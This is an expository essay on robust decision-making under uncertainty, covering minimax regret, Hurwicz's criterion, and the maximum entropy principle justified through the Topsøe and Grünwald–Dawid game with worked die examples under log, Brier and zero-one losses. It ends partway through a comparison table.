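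With log loss, the value of information is the mutual information between the coin and the tosses. For one toss with a weight of 0.6 on the two-headed coin, the mixture's entropy is 0.722 bits and the average entropy of the coins is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 bits. The difference, 0.322 bits, equals the forecaster's regret. This equality is the redundancy-capacity theorem of information theory, which Grünwald and Dawid extend from log loss to other losses. Log loss is also the length of a codeword, so regret is the number of extra bits needed to compress data without knowing their source, which engineers call redundancy. Capacity is the most information a channel can carry. If a sender picks a coin and a receiver sees one toss, the toss conveys at most 0.322 bits on average about which coin the sender picked.

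The theorem also explains why the greatest regret never reaches 1 bit, however long the run. The tosses can only reveal which of the two coins is in use, and that is at most 1 bit of information. With k possible coins the limit is log₂ k bits, so even with a thousand coins the greatest regret over an entire run is less than 10 bits.

When the parameter can take any value in a range, as a defect rate can, the worst-case prior for regret typically puts all its weight on a few separate values. Grünwald and Dawid note that in regular problems this prior approaches a fixed distribution, the Jeffreys prior, as the sample grows. For a proportion, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(½, ½). An inspector who started from it and found five defective parts among 100 would put the chance that the next part is defective at 5.4%. Unlike Wald's prior, the worst-case prior for regret under log loss doesn't keep narrowing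 as the planned sample grows.

The forecast that minimises regret depends on what the benchmark forecaster is assumed to know. Here, the benchmark forecaster knows which coin it is but not how the tosses will land. If they also knew the outcomes in advance, they would have no log loss, so regret would equal loss and the forecast would return to 50%. Choosing a benchmark therefore means deciding which losses count as avoidable, and that decision can't be derived from the mathematics.

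### How an unchosen act changes the choice

Minimising regret also has a drawback. Suppose that act a pays 0 in the first state and 10 in the second, while act b pays 6 and 5. Someone who chooses a could get up to 6 less than the other act would have paid, and someone who chooses b could get up to 5 less, so b has the smaller maximum regret. Now suppose a third act c becomes available, which pays −10 and 15.

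| | Payoffs | Greatest regret without c | Greatest regret with c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 10) | 6 | 6 |
| b | (6, 5) | 5 | 10 |
| c | (−10, 15) | | 16 |

The best payoff in the second state is now 15, so b's regret there doubles to 10, and a becomes the best choice. The decision maker doesn't want c, yet its presence changes their preference between a and b. A decision maker who can randomise switches less sharply, raising the probability of choosing a from 5/11 to 10/11 and never choosing c. Someone who instead maximises the lowest payoff picks b from either menu.

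This is menu dependence, a violation of the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives. Manski notes that Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret on this ground in 1954. The appearance of c gives no reason to think differently about the states, because the payoffs were known all along. In other cases a new option can carry information, as when an unexpectedly good dish on a menu suggests a good cook.

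A person with a single prior never has this problem, even if they minimise expected regret. Expected regret subtracts each act's expected payoff from a benchmark that is the same for every act on the menu, so changing the benchmark can't change their order. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses this contrast to identify ambiguity, the lack of a single probability, with failures of the independence axiom. On this reading, menu dependence reflects ambiguity, but it can still do harm. A seller who knew that a customer followed the rule could steer them from b to a by displaying a c that nobody would buy.

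### Milnor's axioms and Hurwicz's weighting

In 1954 Milnor published axioms for games against nature that show exactly which conditions each rule violates. Three of these conditions matter most here.

| Rule | Unaffected by a loss added to every act in one state | Ranking of two acts unaffected by a third | Unaffected by splitting a state into two identical ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | No | Yes | Yes |
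| Minimax regret | Yes | No | Yes |
| Equal probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |

No reasonable rule can satisfy all three. Suppose the payoffs (1, −1) were better than (0, 0). If we subtract 1 from both acts in the first state and add 1 to both in the second, the ranking must stay the same, so (0, 0) is better than (−1, 1). But (−1, 1) is just (1, −1) with the states relabelled, and someone who knows nothing about the states should rank those two equally, which is a contradiction. A similar contradiction follows if (1, −1) is worse than (0, 0), so the two acts must tie, as if the states were equally likely. Similar reasoning applies to three states, so if we split the first state in two, the payoffs become (1, 1, −1), which beat (0, 0, 0) even though the acts tied before the split.

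Chernoff had run into a similar problem. No rule met all the properties on his list, and when he dropped one, the only rule left was to treat all states as equally likely. Under that rule, the coin forecast depends on how the forecaster divides up the states. If the forecaster distinguishes between old and new fair coins, the two-headed coin's starting probability falls from a half to a third. Nordbrock's later paper, *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974), lists eight desirable properties that no common rule satisfies in general, and finds conditions under which a repeated form of minimax regret satisfies them all.

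Another way to reduce the pessimism is to score each act by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that Leonid Hurwicz suggested this in 1951. In the extreme example with losses of (10, 0) and (9.99, 9.98), the first act becomes the better choice once the best case receives a weight of slightly more than 0.1%.

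When Hurwicz's rule is applied to the coin forecaster's expected losses, the best forecast never does worse with the two-headed coin than with the fair one. The weight on the best case, which looks like a degree of optimism, therefore acts as a prior probability that the coin is two-headed. A forecaster who gives the best case a weight of 1% will, after ten heads, put the chance of another head at about 96%. Only a weight of exactly zero prevents learning.

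In general, however, Hurwicz's rule ignores every payoff between the best and the worst. With four states, it ranks payoffs of (0, 10, 10, 10) and (0, 0, 0, 10) equally. Hurwicz also proved that any rule meeting four plausible conditions depends only on the best and worst cases. One condition is that merging two states doesn't matter when neither act distinguishes between them. The 2020 essay shows that the four conditions contradict one another if one adds that an act should be preferred when it is never worse than another and sometimes better.

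### When the greatest regret is small

Savage didn't think minimising regret was always wise either. He imagined an even-money bet, made in the early 1950s, that internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. Taking the bet and refusing it have the same greatest regret, so a person following the rule would toss a fair coin to decide, although almost anyone would have refused. A person minimising the greatest loss would sensibly refuse this bet, but would also refuse an even-money bet that the engines would survive.

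Savage would accept the rule when its greatest regret was small compared with the losses that other serious candidates might bring. That often happens when observations are easy to get, as in forecasting a long run of tosses with a regret of less than 1 bit. In one of Savage's examples, Peter is certain that 55% of a large electorate voted for a measure, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against it. They must place one joint bet on the result. With no further evidence they can only toss a coin, and each thinks the bet has a 50% chance of being wrong. If they agree to follow the majority in a random sample of 1,001 ballots, each puts that chance at about 0.0008. They can agree to this plan even though no sample would change either man's mind.

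## A die with a known average: why maximum entropy is the cautious forecast

The coin forecaster had to allow for only two possible coins, but evidence often leaves far more possibilities open. In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, the physicist Edwin Jaynes described a die that someone has tossed a number of times. We learn only that the average number of spots was 4.5, rather than the 3.5 we would expect from a fair die. Jaynes asked what probability we should assign to each face on the next toss, given "this information, and nothing else" (quoted in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*).

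Very different dice have an average of 4.5. One might land on 4 half the time and on 5 the other half. Another might show a six half the time and each other face one time in ten. The credal set Γ for this problem contains every distribution over the six faces whose average is 4.5. (This treats the reported average as the die's true average, which is safe only after many tosses. A fair die averages 4.5 or more in about 4% of runs of ten.)

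### Jaynes's principle and its justifications

Jaynes chose the distribution in Γ with the greatest Shannon entropy,

H(P) = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of face x and the sum runs over the faces. The formula comes from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and it equals the average log loss of a forecaster who announces the true probabilities. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A fair die has an entropy of 1.792 nats, and a die that always lands on the same face has an entropy of zero. The maximum entropy principle is the rule of adopting whichever distribution has the greatest entropy among those that fit one's information.

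In *Prior Probabilities*, Jaynes (1968) argued from Wald's work that, once the loss and sampling distribution are fixed, only a prior gives a rational basis for choosing among admissible rules. Savage accepted that two people with the same information could hold different priors. Jaynes thought this inconsistent and proposed maximum entropy as an impersonal rule that "assumes the least" about the unknown quantity. He applied it only to "testable" information, meaning information that any proposed distribution can be checked against. An average of 4.5 is testable, but a report that someone was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might exceed 100 is not.

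Even if we agree to assume as little as possible, we need a reason to measure assumptions by Shannon's formula. The physicist Willard Gibbs used the same procedure in 1902 without clearly explaining his choice of function, and Jaynes reports that sixty years of controversy followed. Jaynes's own defence relied partly on counting. Among all possible sequences of 100 tosses that average 4.5, about 100,000 times as many have frequencies close to the maximum entropy distribution as have 50 sixes and ten of each other face. For 1,000 tosses the ratio is about 10⁵⁰.

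The counting is correct, but it gives every sequence the same weight. That makes sense for a fair die, but an average of 4.5 is evidence that this die isn't fair. If someone has weighted it to favour sixes, the likely sequences depend on how they did it. Jaynes accepted that the predicted frequencies are overwhelmingly likely only if the information includes every constraint at work in the experiment. He thought maximum entropy was most useful when its predictions failed, because the failure could reveal a missing constraint. For example, Gibbs's distribution gave the wrong heat capacities because energy comes in discrete levels, which nobody knew in 1900.

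Grünwald and Dawid cite a long dispute over the maximum entropy principle, involving philosophers such as Bas van Fraassen, Abner Shimony and Brian Skyrms, and say the reasons offered for the principle are often unclear. One complaint is that maximum entropy can conflict with ordinary conditioning on evidence. Grünwald and Dawid's game doesn't remove that conflict, but it gives a reason to use Shannon's formula that doesn't require counting sequences.

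### The proof

In the game, the forecaster announces a probability q(x) for each face x, and nature chooses a distribution from Γ. If face x comes up, the forecaster loses −ln q(x). When the evidence fixes an average, as it does here, Grünwald and Dawid find the saddle point in a few steps.

1. Look for a distribution of the form p\*(x) = exp(α₀ + αx) with an average of 4.5. Distributions of this form make each face more likely than the one below it by a constant factor (or less likely, if α is negative). As α increases, the average moves continuously from near 1 to near 6, so some value of α gives 4.5. That value is 0.371, which makes the factor 1.449 and α₀ equal to −3.283.

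2. The loss from announcing p\* is −ln p\*(x) = 3.283 − 0.371x, a straight line in the number of spots. Its expected value therefore depends only on the average number of spots, and is 1.614 nats under every distribution in Γ. So p\* is an equalizer. Since p\* itself belongs to Γ, 1.614 is also its entropy.

3. No distribution in Γ has a greater entropy. The entropy of P is the least expected loss that any forecast can achieve under P, so it can't exceed the loss from announcing p\*, which is 1.614.

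4. No forecast has a better guarantee. If nature chooses p\*, every forecast has an expected loss of at least 1.614, because the best reply to a distribution under log loss is to announce that distribution. Every forecast's worst case is therefore at least 1.614, and p\* achieves this figure.

Step 4 uses the fact that a forecaster who believes p minimizes expected loss by announcing p. This follows from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1. Announcing q instead raises the expected loss by −Σ p(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)], which is at least Σ p(x) − Σ q(x) = 0 and is positive unless q equals p.

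The forecast and its losses are as follows.

| Face | Probability | Log loss in nats | Log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 2.912 | 4.20 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 2.541 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 2.170 | 3.13 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 1.799 | 2.60 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 1.428 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 1.057 | 1.52 |

The proof resembles the one for the inspector's estimate, since both find a Bayes act with constant expected loss. But p\* is easier to regard as a belief than the 0.4 chance of rain in the umbrella example. Someone who believes p\* has a strict reason to announce it, because any other forecast has a higher expected loss, whereas believing in the 0.4 chance gave no reason to choose the cautious act.

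Grünwald and Dawid also stress that the game does not require the forecaster to announce a distribution from Γ. A forecast with an average of 3 or 5 is allowed. The best forecast agrees with the evidence anyway, and this is a result of the argument, not an assumption.

### How the forecast compares with others

One alternative is to ignore the average and give every face a probability of one sixth. Another is to guess that the die is weighted towards six and announce 50% for six and 10% for each other face, which also gives an average of 4.5. The table shows the expected loss from each forecast, in nats, for several dice with this average.

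| True die | Maximum entropy | Uniform | Half on six | If the die were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5, equally often | 1.614 | 1.792 | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| 3 or 6, equally often | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.498 | 0.693 |
| 1 (30%) or 6 (70%) | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.176 | 0.611 |
| 6 half the time, others 10% each | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.498 | 1.498 |
| Maximum entropy distribution | 1.614 | 1.792 | 1.743 | 1.614 |

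The maximum entropy forecast's loss is 0.178 nats lower than the uniform forecast's under every distribution in Γ. Caution worked much less well in Wald's estimate of a defect rate, which was less accurate than the plain frequency at most proportions. The gain here comes from the evidence about the average, since without it the maximum entropy forecast would itself be uniform.

The cautious forecast can do worse than a good guess. The forecast with half its probability on six does better whenever the chance of a six is above 43%. A forecaster who knows something about how the die was weighted should use that knowledge to narrow Γ from the start. Without such knowledge, a forecaster who puts half the probability on six risks an expected loss of 2.303.

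The guarantee also fails if the true average is below 4.5. If the die is fair, the maximum entropy forecast has an expected loss of 1.985, compared with 1.792 for the uniform forecast. It beats the uniform forecast only if the true average is above 4.02. A true average above 4.5 does no harm, because the forecast's loss falls as the number of spots rises. At an average of 5, for example, the expected loss is 1.428. So the forecast is also the robust one for someone who knows only that the average is *at least* 4.5. Someone who doubts the reported figure could allow any average from, say, 4.2 to 4.8, and nature would then choose 4.2, the value closest to a fair die's average of 3.5.

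### Topsøe's game and its rediscovery

Grünwald and Dawid credit the game to the Danish mathematician Flemming Topsøe. *Information Theoretical Optimization Techniques* (Topsøe, 1979) describes an observer who chooses a code for recording the state of a physical system, while nature chooses a distribution consistent with how the observer prepared the system. The observer's loss is the average codeword length.

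Topsøe proved that for any convex set of distributions over discrete outcomes whose entropies have a finite upper limit, the value of the game is that limit and the forecaster has exactly one best code. This holds even if the set is not closed. For instance, if the forecaster knows only that a coin's chance of heads is greater than 0.6, nature has no best choice because it can always get closer to 0.6, but the forecaster's best choice is still to announce 0.6.

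He also showed that the worst-case loss of any other forecast q is at least the maximum entropy plus the extra loss q would cause if the maximum entropy distribution were true. For the uniform forecast of the die, this extra loss is 0.178 nats, and the bound equals the worst-case loss. For the forecast that puts half its probability on six, the bound is 1.743 nats, while the worst-case loss is 2.303 nats.

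In *A Quantitative Theory of Cognition with Applications*, Topsøe (2014) writes that he and Pfaffelhuber independently showed how game theory bears on this kind of inference, and that later authors often overlooked both of them. Topsøe says he learned of Pfaffelhuber's work only about 15 years before writing this. He had also hoped to discuss the game with Jaynes at a conference in Paris in 1993, but Jaynes was too ill to take part and never took account of the argument.

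The mathematician Peter Doyle found the same proof and presented it in *Why maximize entropy?* (1982) as a game with God, who announces the constraints and then picks the real distribution. The player receives the logarithm of the ratio between the probability they forecast for the actual outcome and its probability under the uniform distribution. For Jaynes's die, announcing p\* earns 0.178 nats on average, compared with zero for announcing the uniform distribution.

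Doyle worried that the logarithmic payment might have been chosen to give the desired answer, since any distribution maximises some function. His first justification for the logarithm was that it measures surprise, and that the surprises of independent events should add up. Two days later he added a better one, from a conversation with the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz. Under a logarithmic payment, a player who knows the true distribution always does best to announce it. Other payment rules have this property too, but with three or more outcomes, the logarithm is essentially the only one that depends solely on the probability the player gave to the outcome that occurred. The game therefore justifies Shannon's formula only for someone whose losses are logarithmic.

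### Why the set must be convex

Doyle ended by asking for which sets of distributions the result holds, and guessed that they would have to be convex. A coin toss shows why. Suppose a forecaster knows that the chance of heads is exactly 1/4 or exactly 3/4. Both distributions have an entropy of 0.811 bits, so that is the maximum entropy in the set. But the forecaster can't guarantee an expected loss that low. Announcing 3/4 gives an expected loss of 0.811 bits if the chance is 3/4, but 1.604 bits if it is 1/4. The lowest expected loss the forecaster can guarantee is 1 bit, by announcing 1/2.

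We can close the gap by adding every average of the two coins, so that Γ contains all chances from 1/4 to 3/4. The greatest entropy is now 1 bit, at a chance of one half, which matches the guarantee. Adding the averages doesn't change what any forecast can guarantee, because a forecast's expected loss under an average of two distributions is the average of its expected losses under each, so it never exceeds the larger one.

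Topsøe gives an extreme example, in which every distribution in the set makes one outcome certain. A die has the same number on all six faces, but the forecaster doesn't know which number. Every possible die has zero entropy, yet the lowest loss a forecaster can guarantee is 1.792 nats, the same as for a fair die. Maximizing entropy directly over this set would make all six dice equally good choices, but announcing any one of them risks an infinite loss.

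Convexity also explains why the result holds for sets not defined by averages. Suppose p\* has the greatest entropy in a convex set, but a forecaster who announces p\* has an expected loss greater than that entropy under some distribution P in the set. Mixing a small enough amount of P into p\* would then produce a distribution that is still in the set but has greater entropy than p\*. This is impossible, so the entropy of p\* is an upper limit on the forecaster's expected loss. In such sets p\* need not be an equalizer, because the expected loss may be smaller under some distributions.

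Filling in the mixtures also requires choosing what counts as a mixture. Picking one of the two coins at random is the same as using a fair coin for a single toss, but not for a run of tosses if nature must keep the coin it picked. In that case, the mixture with the greatest entropy gives each coin a probability of one half, and a forecaster who adopts it starts at 50%, moves to 62.5% after one head and reaches 70% after two. If nature may change coins between tosses, the forecast stays at 50%.

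A forecaster who minimises the greatest loss can sometimes learn. The one who faced a fair or two-headed coin never did, because nature could pick the fair coin, the noisier of the two, with certainty. Here the two coins are equally noisy, so nature gains more by leaving the forecaster unsure which it has picked.

### Codes and bets

Grünwald and Dawid name data compression and a form of gambling as two activities for which log loss is clearly the right way to score a forecast.

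Suppose someone must transmit the results of many tosses in zeros and ones. No codeword can be the beginning of another, or the receiver couldn't tell where each one ends. If the codeword for result x has length κ(x) and the code wastes no digits, the numbers 2^(−κ(x)) add up to one, like probabilities. Choosing a code is therefore the same as choosing a forecast, and the length of each codeword is the forecast's log loss in bits when that result occurs. The last column of the forecast table gives the ideal lengths for Jaynes's die, from 4.20 bits for a one to 1.52 bits for a six.

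Real codewords have whole numbers of digits, but a sender can come as close as they like to the ideal average length by encoding long blocks of tosses together. For the cautious code, that length is 2.328 bits per toss for every die with an average of 4.5. A code designed for a fair die would need 2.585 bits, so the cautious code makes the message about 10% shorter.

In Kelly gambling, a bettor divides all their wealth among the possible outcomes in each round to maximize its long-run growth. Suppose a bookmaker treats the die as fair and pays six times the stake on the winning face. If a bettor stakes a share q(x) of their wealth on each face x, their wealth is multiplied by 6q(x) when x comes up. The natural logarithm of this factor is 1.792 minus the log loss of q. For a bettor who divides their wealth according to p\*, the logarithm of wealth therefore grows by an average of 0.178 nats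 per toss, which corresponds to 19.5% growth per toss.

This holds even if the tosses have no stable probabilities. Because the log loss of p\* is linear in the number of spots, the bettor's total gain over a run of a given length depends only on the run's average. If that average is exactly 4.5, wealth grows by a factor of 1.195 per toss, regardless of which faces come up or in what order. A bettor who splits their wealth evenly ends where they started. One who puts half on six and a tenth on each other face does better if there are many sixes, but loses 40% of their wealth on every toss if the die lands only on 4 and 5.

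For these two uses, the maximum entropy distribution can be justified without relying on any view of what it means to assume the least. The theorem gives no guarantee for other uses of probabilities, which may involve different losses.

### Beliefs about sentences that no proof can settle

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant applied the same idea to logic. The standard axioms of set theory don't settle how many infinite sizes lie between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. There could be none, one or more than one. A model is a structure in which all the axioms hold, and every sentence of the language is either true or false in it. Garrabrant asks how to choose a model at random when the axioms allow many.

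*Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* proposes assigning probabilities to sentences so that the score is as high as possible in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the model. The score is a weighted sum, over all sentences, of the logarithm of the probability given to each sentence's truth value in that model. The weights are positive and add up to one, and Garrabrant suggests making them smaller for longer sentences. The negative of the score is a weighted average of log losses.

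For example, a toy language might have three sentences: "none", with a weight of one half, and "exactly one" and "more than one", with a weight of one quarter each. Assigning a probability of one half to every sentence loses 1 bit in every model. But those probabilities add up to 1.5, and they should add up to 1 because exactly one of the sentences is true. The best assignment is 39.7% for "none" and 30.2% for each of the others, which loses 0.926 bits in every model.

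Garrabrant never requires the probabilities to be coherent, that is, to come from some probability distribution over models. Coherence follows from the game, much as the die forecast's average of 4.5 did. Suppose that the probability of a sentence A differs from the sum of the probabilities of "A and B" and "A and not B". Garrabrant shows how to adjust all three so that the sum is correct and the score improves by the same amount in every model, so the original assignment can't have been the best. He therefore proposes to measure an assignment's incoherence by the most that its score can be improved in all models at once. Assigning one half to each toy sentence gives an incoherence of 0.074 bits.

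In an infinite language, a forecaster who gave every sentence probability one half would have an infinite loss if the sentences weren't weighted. With weights, that forecaster's loss is exactly 1 bit, so any best assignment loses at most 1 bit. This bound keeps each undecided sentence's probability away from 0 and 1, by a margin that depends on the sentence's weight. Garrabrant uses the bound to prove that a best assignment exists. It is also unique, because two best assignments could be combined into a third that scored better than their average in every model.

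In a finite language, the loss is still the same in every model. Giving zero probability to a sentence that might be true risks an infinite loss, so the best assignment gives every model some probability, and nature would not use a model in which the forecaster lost less than in others. This argument fails in an infinite language, where a single model can have zero probability. Garrabrant conjectured that the loss is constant there too, but had not proved it.

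No one can calculate the best assignment exactly, either, because a coherent assignment gives every theorem a probability of 1, and no algorithm can decide which sentences of set theory are theorems. In *Worst Case Bayes Open Problems*, Garrabrant asks whether a computer could approximate the assignment. His candidate procedure starts by giving every sentence a probability of one half, then runs a program that proves statements of the form "exactly one of these sentences is true". After each proof, it adjusts the probabilities of those sentences so that they add up to 1, while keeping the score equal in all models. He leaves open whether the results converge on the best assignment.

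A more basic problem is that the 39.7% for "none" comes entirely from the weights. With equal weights, each sentence would get one third. The weights depend on how long each sentence is in some notation, which has no bearing on set theory, whereas the average of 4.5 was a fact about the die. Garrabrant himself thinks Abram Demski's method gives a much better prior. It draws sentences at random according to their weights and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. In the toy language this gives "none" 37.5%, which also depends on the weights.

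## The same die with other losses: the general Grünwald–Dawid theorem

Log loss suits people who compress data or bet shares of their wealth, but a weather office may score its forecasters by squared error, and a player in a guessing game cares only about being right. Grünwald and Dawid therefore extended the maximum entropy result to arbitrary losses. The cautious act is still a best reply to the distribution in Γ with the greatest entropy, but each loss has its own entropy. For the die with an average of 4.5, three common losses lead to three different distributions.

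### The general theorem

For any loss L, the entropy H(P) is again the least expected loss under P, or the infimum (greatest lower bound) of L(P, a) if no act attains a minimum. In symbols, a saddle point is a pair (P\*, ζ\*) with a finite expected loss, where P\* belongs to Γ, ζ\* is a possibly randomised act, and

L(P\*, ζ\*) ≤ L(P\*, ζ) for every act ζ,

L(P, ζ\*) ≤ L(P\*, ζ\*) for every P in Γ.

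If such a pair exists, then P\* has the greatest entropy in Γ, and ζ\* is both a Bayes act against P\* and a robust Bayes act.

The proof follows the one for log loss, with the second condition in place of the equalizer property. By the first condition, ζ\* is a Bayes act against P\*, so H(P\*) = L(P\*, ζ\*). For any P in Γ, H(P) ≤ L(P, ζ\*) ≤ H(P\*), so no distribution in Γ has greater entropy than P\*. The worst-case expected loss of any act ζ is at least L(P\*, ζ), which is at least H(P\*), so no act has a smaller worst-case expected loss than ζ\*.

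Under the theorem, a Bayes act against P\* need not be cautious. In the umbrella problem, every lottery was a Bayes act when the chance of rain was 0.4, but only the one-in-five lottery guaranteed a loss of 1.6.

### When a saddle point exists

If there are finitely many outcomes, the loss is bounded, and Γ is closed and convex, then the game has a value and some distribution in Γ attains the greatest entropy. A cautious act also exists if the possible lists of losses, one loss per outcome, form a closed set. They always do when the decision maker randomises over finitely many acts. They don't when the decision maker may name any number above zero and then loses that number, and no cautious act exists in that case because a smaller number is always better. Log loss is unbounded, so these conditions don't cover it even for a die, but the direct proof for the die didn't need them.

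If the unknown quantity can be any real number, nature might also keep moving probability towards infinity without ever reaching a best choice. Grünwald and Dawid rule this out by requiring Γ to be tight, which means that for any small ε, one bounded region has probability above 1 − ε under every distribution in Γ. If Γ is also convex and closed, and each act's loss has an upper limit and never drops suddenly at a single outcome, the game has a value and a maximum entropy distribution exists. For unbounded losses they give other conditions, such as requiring the entropy to change smoothly around its maximum. Another result gives a cautious act even when no distribution in Γ attains the greatest entropy.

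None of these theorems covers the ordinary problem of forecasting a quantity with mean 0 and variance 1 under log loss, but a direct argument works. If the forecaster announces the standard normal density, the loss at outcome x is ½ ln(2π) + x²/2. Its expected value is 1.419 nats under every distribution with this mean and variance, so the normal density is an equalizer and the cautious forecast.

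Grünwald and Dawid then halve this density at the two points +1 and −1 and leave it unchanged elsewhere. Single points have probability zero under a normal distribution, so the altered density is still a Bayes act. But if nature chooses +1 or −1 with equal probability, which also gives mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, higher than with the original density. The altered density therefore does not minimize the worst-case loss, even though it is a best reply to the maximum entropy distribution.

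### The Brier score

Under the score that Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, the forecaster gives each face j a probability q(j). The loss is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. If face x comes up, this equals

1 − 2q(x) + Σ q(j)².

As with log loss, a forecaster who knows the true distribution minimizes expected loss by announcing it. The entropy is 1 − Σ p(x)², which is zero for a die that always lands on the same face and 0.833 for a fair one.

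The cautious forecast under log loss was exponential because this made the loss a straight line in the number of spots. The Brier loss is a straight line when the probabilities themselves are. Only one such forecast adds up to 1 and has an average of 4.5:

p\*(x) = 1/6 + (x − 3.5)/17.5.

The probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are 0.024, 0.081, 0.138, 0.195, 0.252 and 0.310. This forecast has an expected loss of 0.776 for every die in Γ, compared with 0.833 for the uniform forecast.

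If the average is above 14/3, or about 4.67, the straight-line formula gives face 1 a negative probability. A saddle point still exists, but its forecast gives face 1 a probability of zero and follows a straight line over the other faces. For an average of 4.8, the probabilities of faces 1 to 6 are 0, 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36.

This forecast gives a one zero probability, although a die with an average of 4.8 can show a one up to 24% of the time. Under log loss, that would risk an infinite loss. Under the Brier score, the forecast still guarantees an expected loss of at most 0.736, and a die that shows a one 24% of the time and a six otherwise gives only 0.717. So the forecast is no longer an equalizer, and it gives a one zero probability only because nature gains nothing by using that face.

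### Guessing the face

Under zero-one loss, a player names a face and loses 1 if the guess is wrong and nothing if it is right. Someone who knows the distribution guesses the most likely face, so the entropy is 1 minus the largest probability, and nature maximizes it by making that probability as small as possible. If no face may have a probability above one quarter, the highest possible average comes from giving one quarter to each of faces 3 to 6. That average is exactly the required 4.5, so the largest probability can't be below one quarter, and the maximum entropy is 0.75.

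A player who believed this distribution would be indifferent between guessing 3, 4, 5 or 6, and might choose among them with equal probability. But a die that shows a 2 37.5% of the time and a 6 otherwise also has an average of 4.5. Against that die, the player would be wrong with probability 0.844, compared with 0.833 for a player who chose among all six faces with equal probability.

The player can keep the chance of a wrong guess to at most 0.75 by guessing 3, 4, 5 and 6 with chances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The guess is then right with chance (x − 2)/10 when the die shows a face x from 2 to 6. Since the die's mean is 4.5, the overall chance of being right is (4.5 − 2)/10 = 0.25 if the die never shows a one, and slightly more if it sometimes does.

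| Face | Worst case, log loss | Worst case, Brier score | Worst case, guessing | Cautious chance of guessing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.024 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.081 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.138 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.195 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.252 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.310 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

For log loss and the Brier score, each distribution has only one best reply, the distribution itself, so finding nature's choice also gives the cautious forecast. In the guessing game, the maximum entropy distribution rules out only guesses of 1 and 2. Grünwald and Dawid give a starker example, in which the player guesses the result of a coin toss and the chance of heads could be anything. Nature chooses a fair coin, against which every guess is equally good. Knowing this is "of no help whatsoever" in finding the cautious act, which is to guess heads half the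 time.

The die player can also guarantee 0.75 by guessing 4, 5 and 6 with chances 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. This strategy does better against any die in Γ that can show a one or a two, but it gives less protection if the reported average is too high. At a true average of 4.2, its worst case is 0.80, compared with 0.78 for the lottery in the table.

### A family of distributions for each loss

As the known average moves from 1 to 6, nature's choices form a family of distributions. Under log loss, this is an exponential family. Grünwald and Dawid call the corresponding family under any loss a generalised exponential family. Under the Brier score, the probabilities in each distribution lie on a straight line across the faces, cut off at zero. In the guessing game, they have a flat top.

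These families keep several properties of the familiar one. The greatest entropy when the average is τ, written h(τ), is also the lowest loss the decision maker can guarantee, and it is a concave function of τ. At τ = 4.5, the guaranteed loss falls at a rate of 0.371 nats per extra spot in the average under log loss, and 0.114 per spot under the Brier score. In the guessing game, h has a corner at 4.5, where the rate of decrease changes from 0.1 to 0.167. The two cautious lotteries correspond to the two sides of this corner.

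In an ordinary exponential family, the member that best fits some data is the one whose average matches theirs. This property carries over only in part to other losses, and it can fail under the Brier score. Grünwald and Dawid consider a quantity that can be −1, 0 or 1 and data that are 90% −1 and 10% +1, with an average of −0.8. The member with that average has probabilities (0.8, 0.2, 0) and a loss of 0.24 on these data, while another member, (0.95, 0.05, 0), has a loss of only 0.195.

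### The Pythagorean inequality

The theorem also has a geometric form. Write D(P, ζ) for the regret L(P, ζ) − H(P), also called the discrepancy between P and ζ, and let ζ₀ be a neutral act, meaning one with the same loss for every outcome. For the die, announcing one sixth for every face is neutral under both log loss and the Brier score, and guessing at random among all six faces is neutral in the guessing game. If (P\*, ζ\*) is a saddle point, then for every P in Γ

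D(P, ζ\*) + D(P\*, ζ₀) ≤ D(P, ζ₀).

Under the Brier score, the discrepancy between two distributions is the squared distance between their lists of probabilities, so the inequality compares the squared sides of a triangle. The cautious forecast is the point of Γ closest to the uniform distribution. The lines from it to the uniform distribution and to any other point of Γ meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. For a die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, the squared distance is 0.276 from the die's distribution to the cautious forecast, 0.057 from the cautious forecast to the uniform distribution, and 0.333 from the die's distribution to the uniform distribution. The first two add up to the third, as in Pythagoras's theorem.

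Switching from the neutral act to the cautious one reduces the expected loss by at least D(P\*, ζ₀), whichever distribution in Γ is true. For the die, this minimum reduction is 0.178 nats under log loss, 0.057 under the Brier score and 0.083 in the guessing game. The reduction is the same for every distribution in Γ exactly when the cautious act is an equalizer.

Imre Csiszár proved a version of this for log loss in 1975. Grünwald and Dawid show that, for any loss with finite entropies, the inequality holds exactly when the game has a saddle point. If Γ is the surface of a sphere and the uniform distribution lies inside it, the inequality fails, and the point of Γ closest to the uniform distribution is not the cautious forecast.

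### Using one worst case for another purpose

All three worst-case distributions come from the same fact, that the die's average is 4.5, yet they put the chance of a one at 5.4%, 2.4% and zero. If one of them were what the evidence supports, it should be safe to use for other decisions. The next table shows the greatest expected loss, over all dice with that average, for a player who adopts one distribution and acts optimally under it. A player with several equally good guesses picks one at random with equal probability.

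| Distribution adopted | Log loss, in nats | Brier score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for log loss | **1.614** | 0.823 | 1 |
| Worst case for Brier score | 1.942 | **0.776** | 1 |
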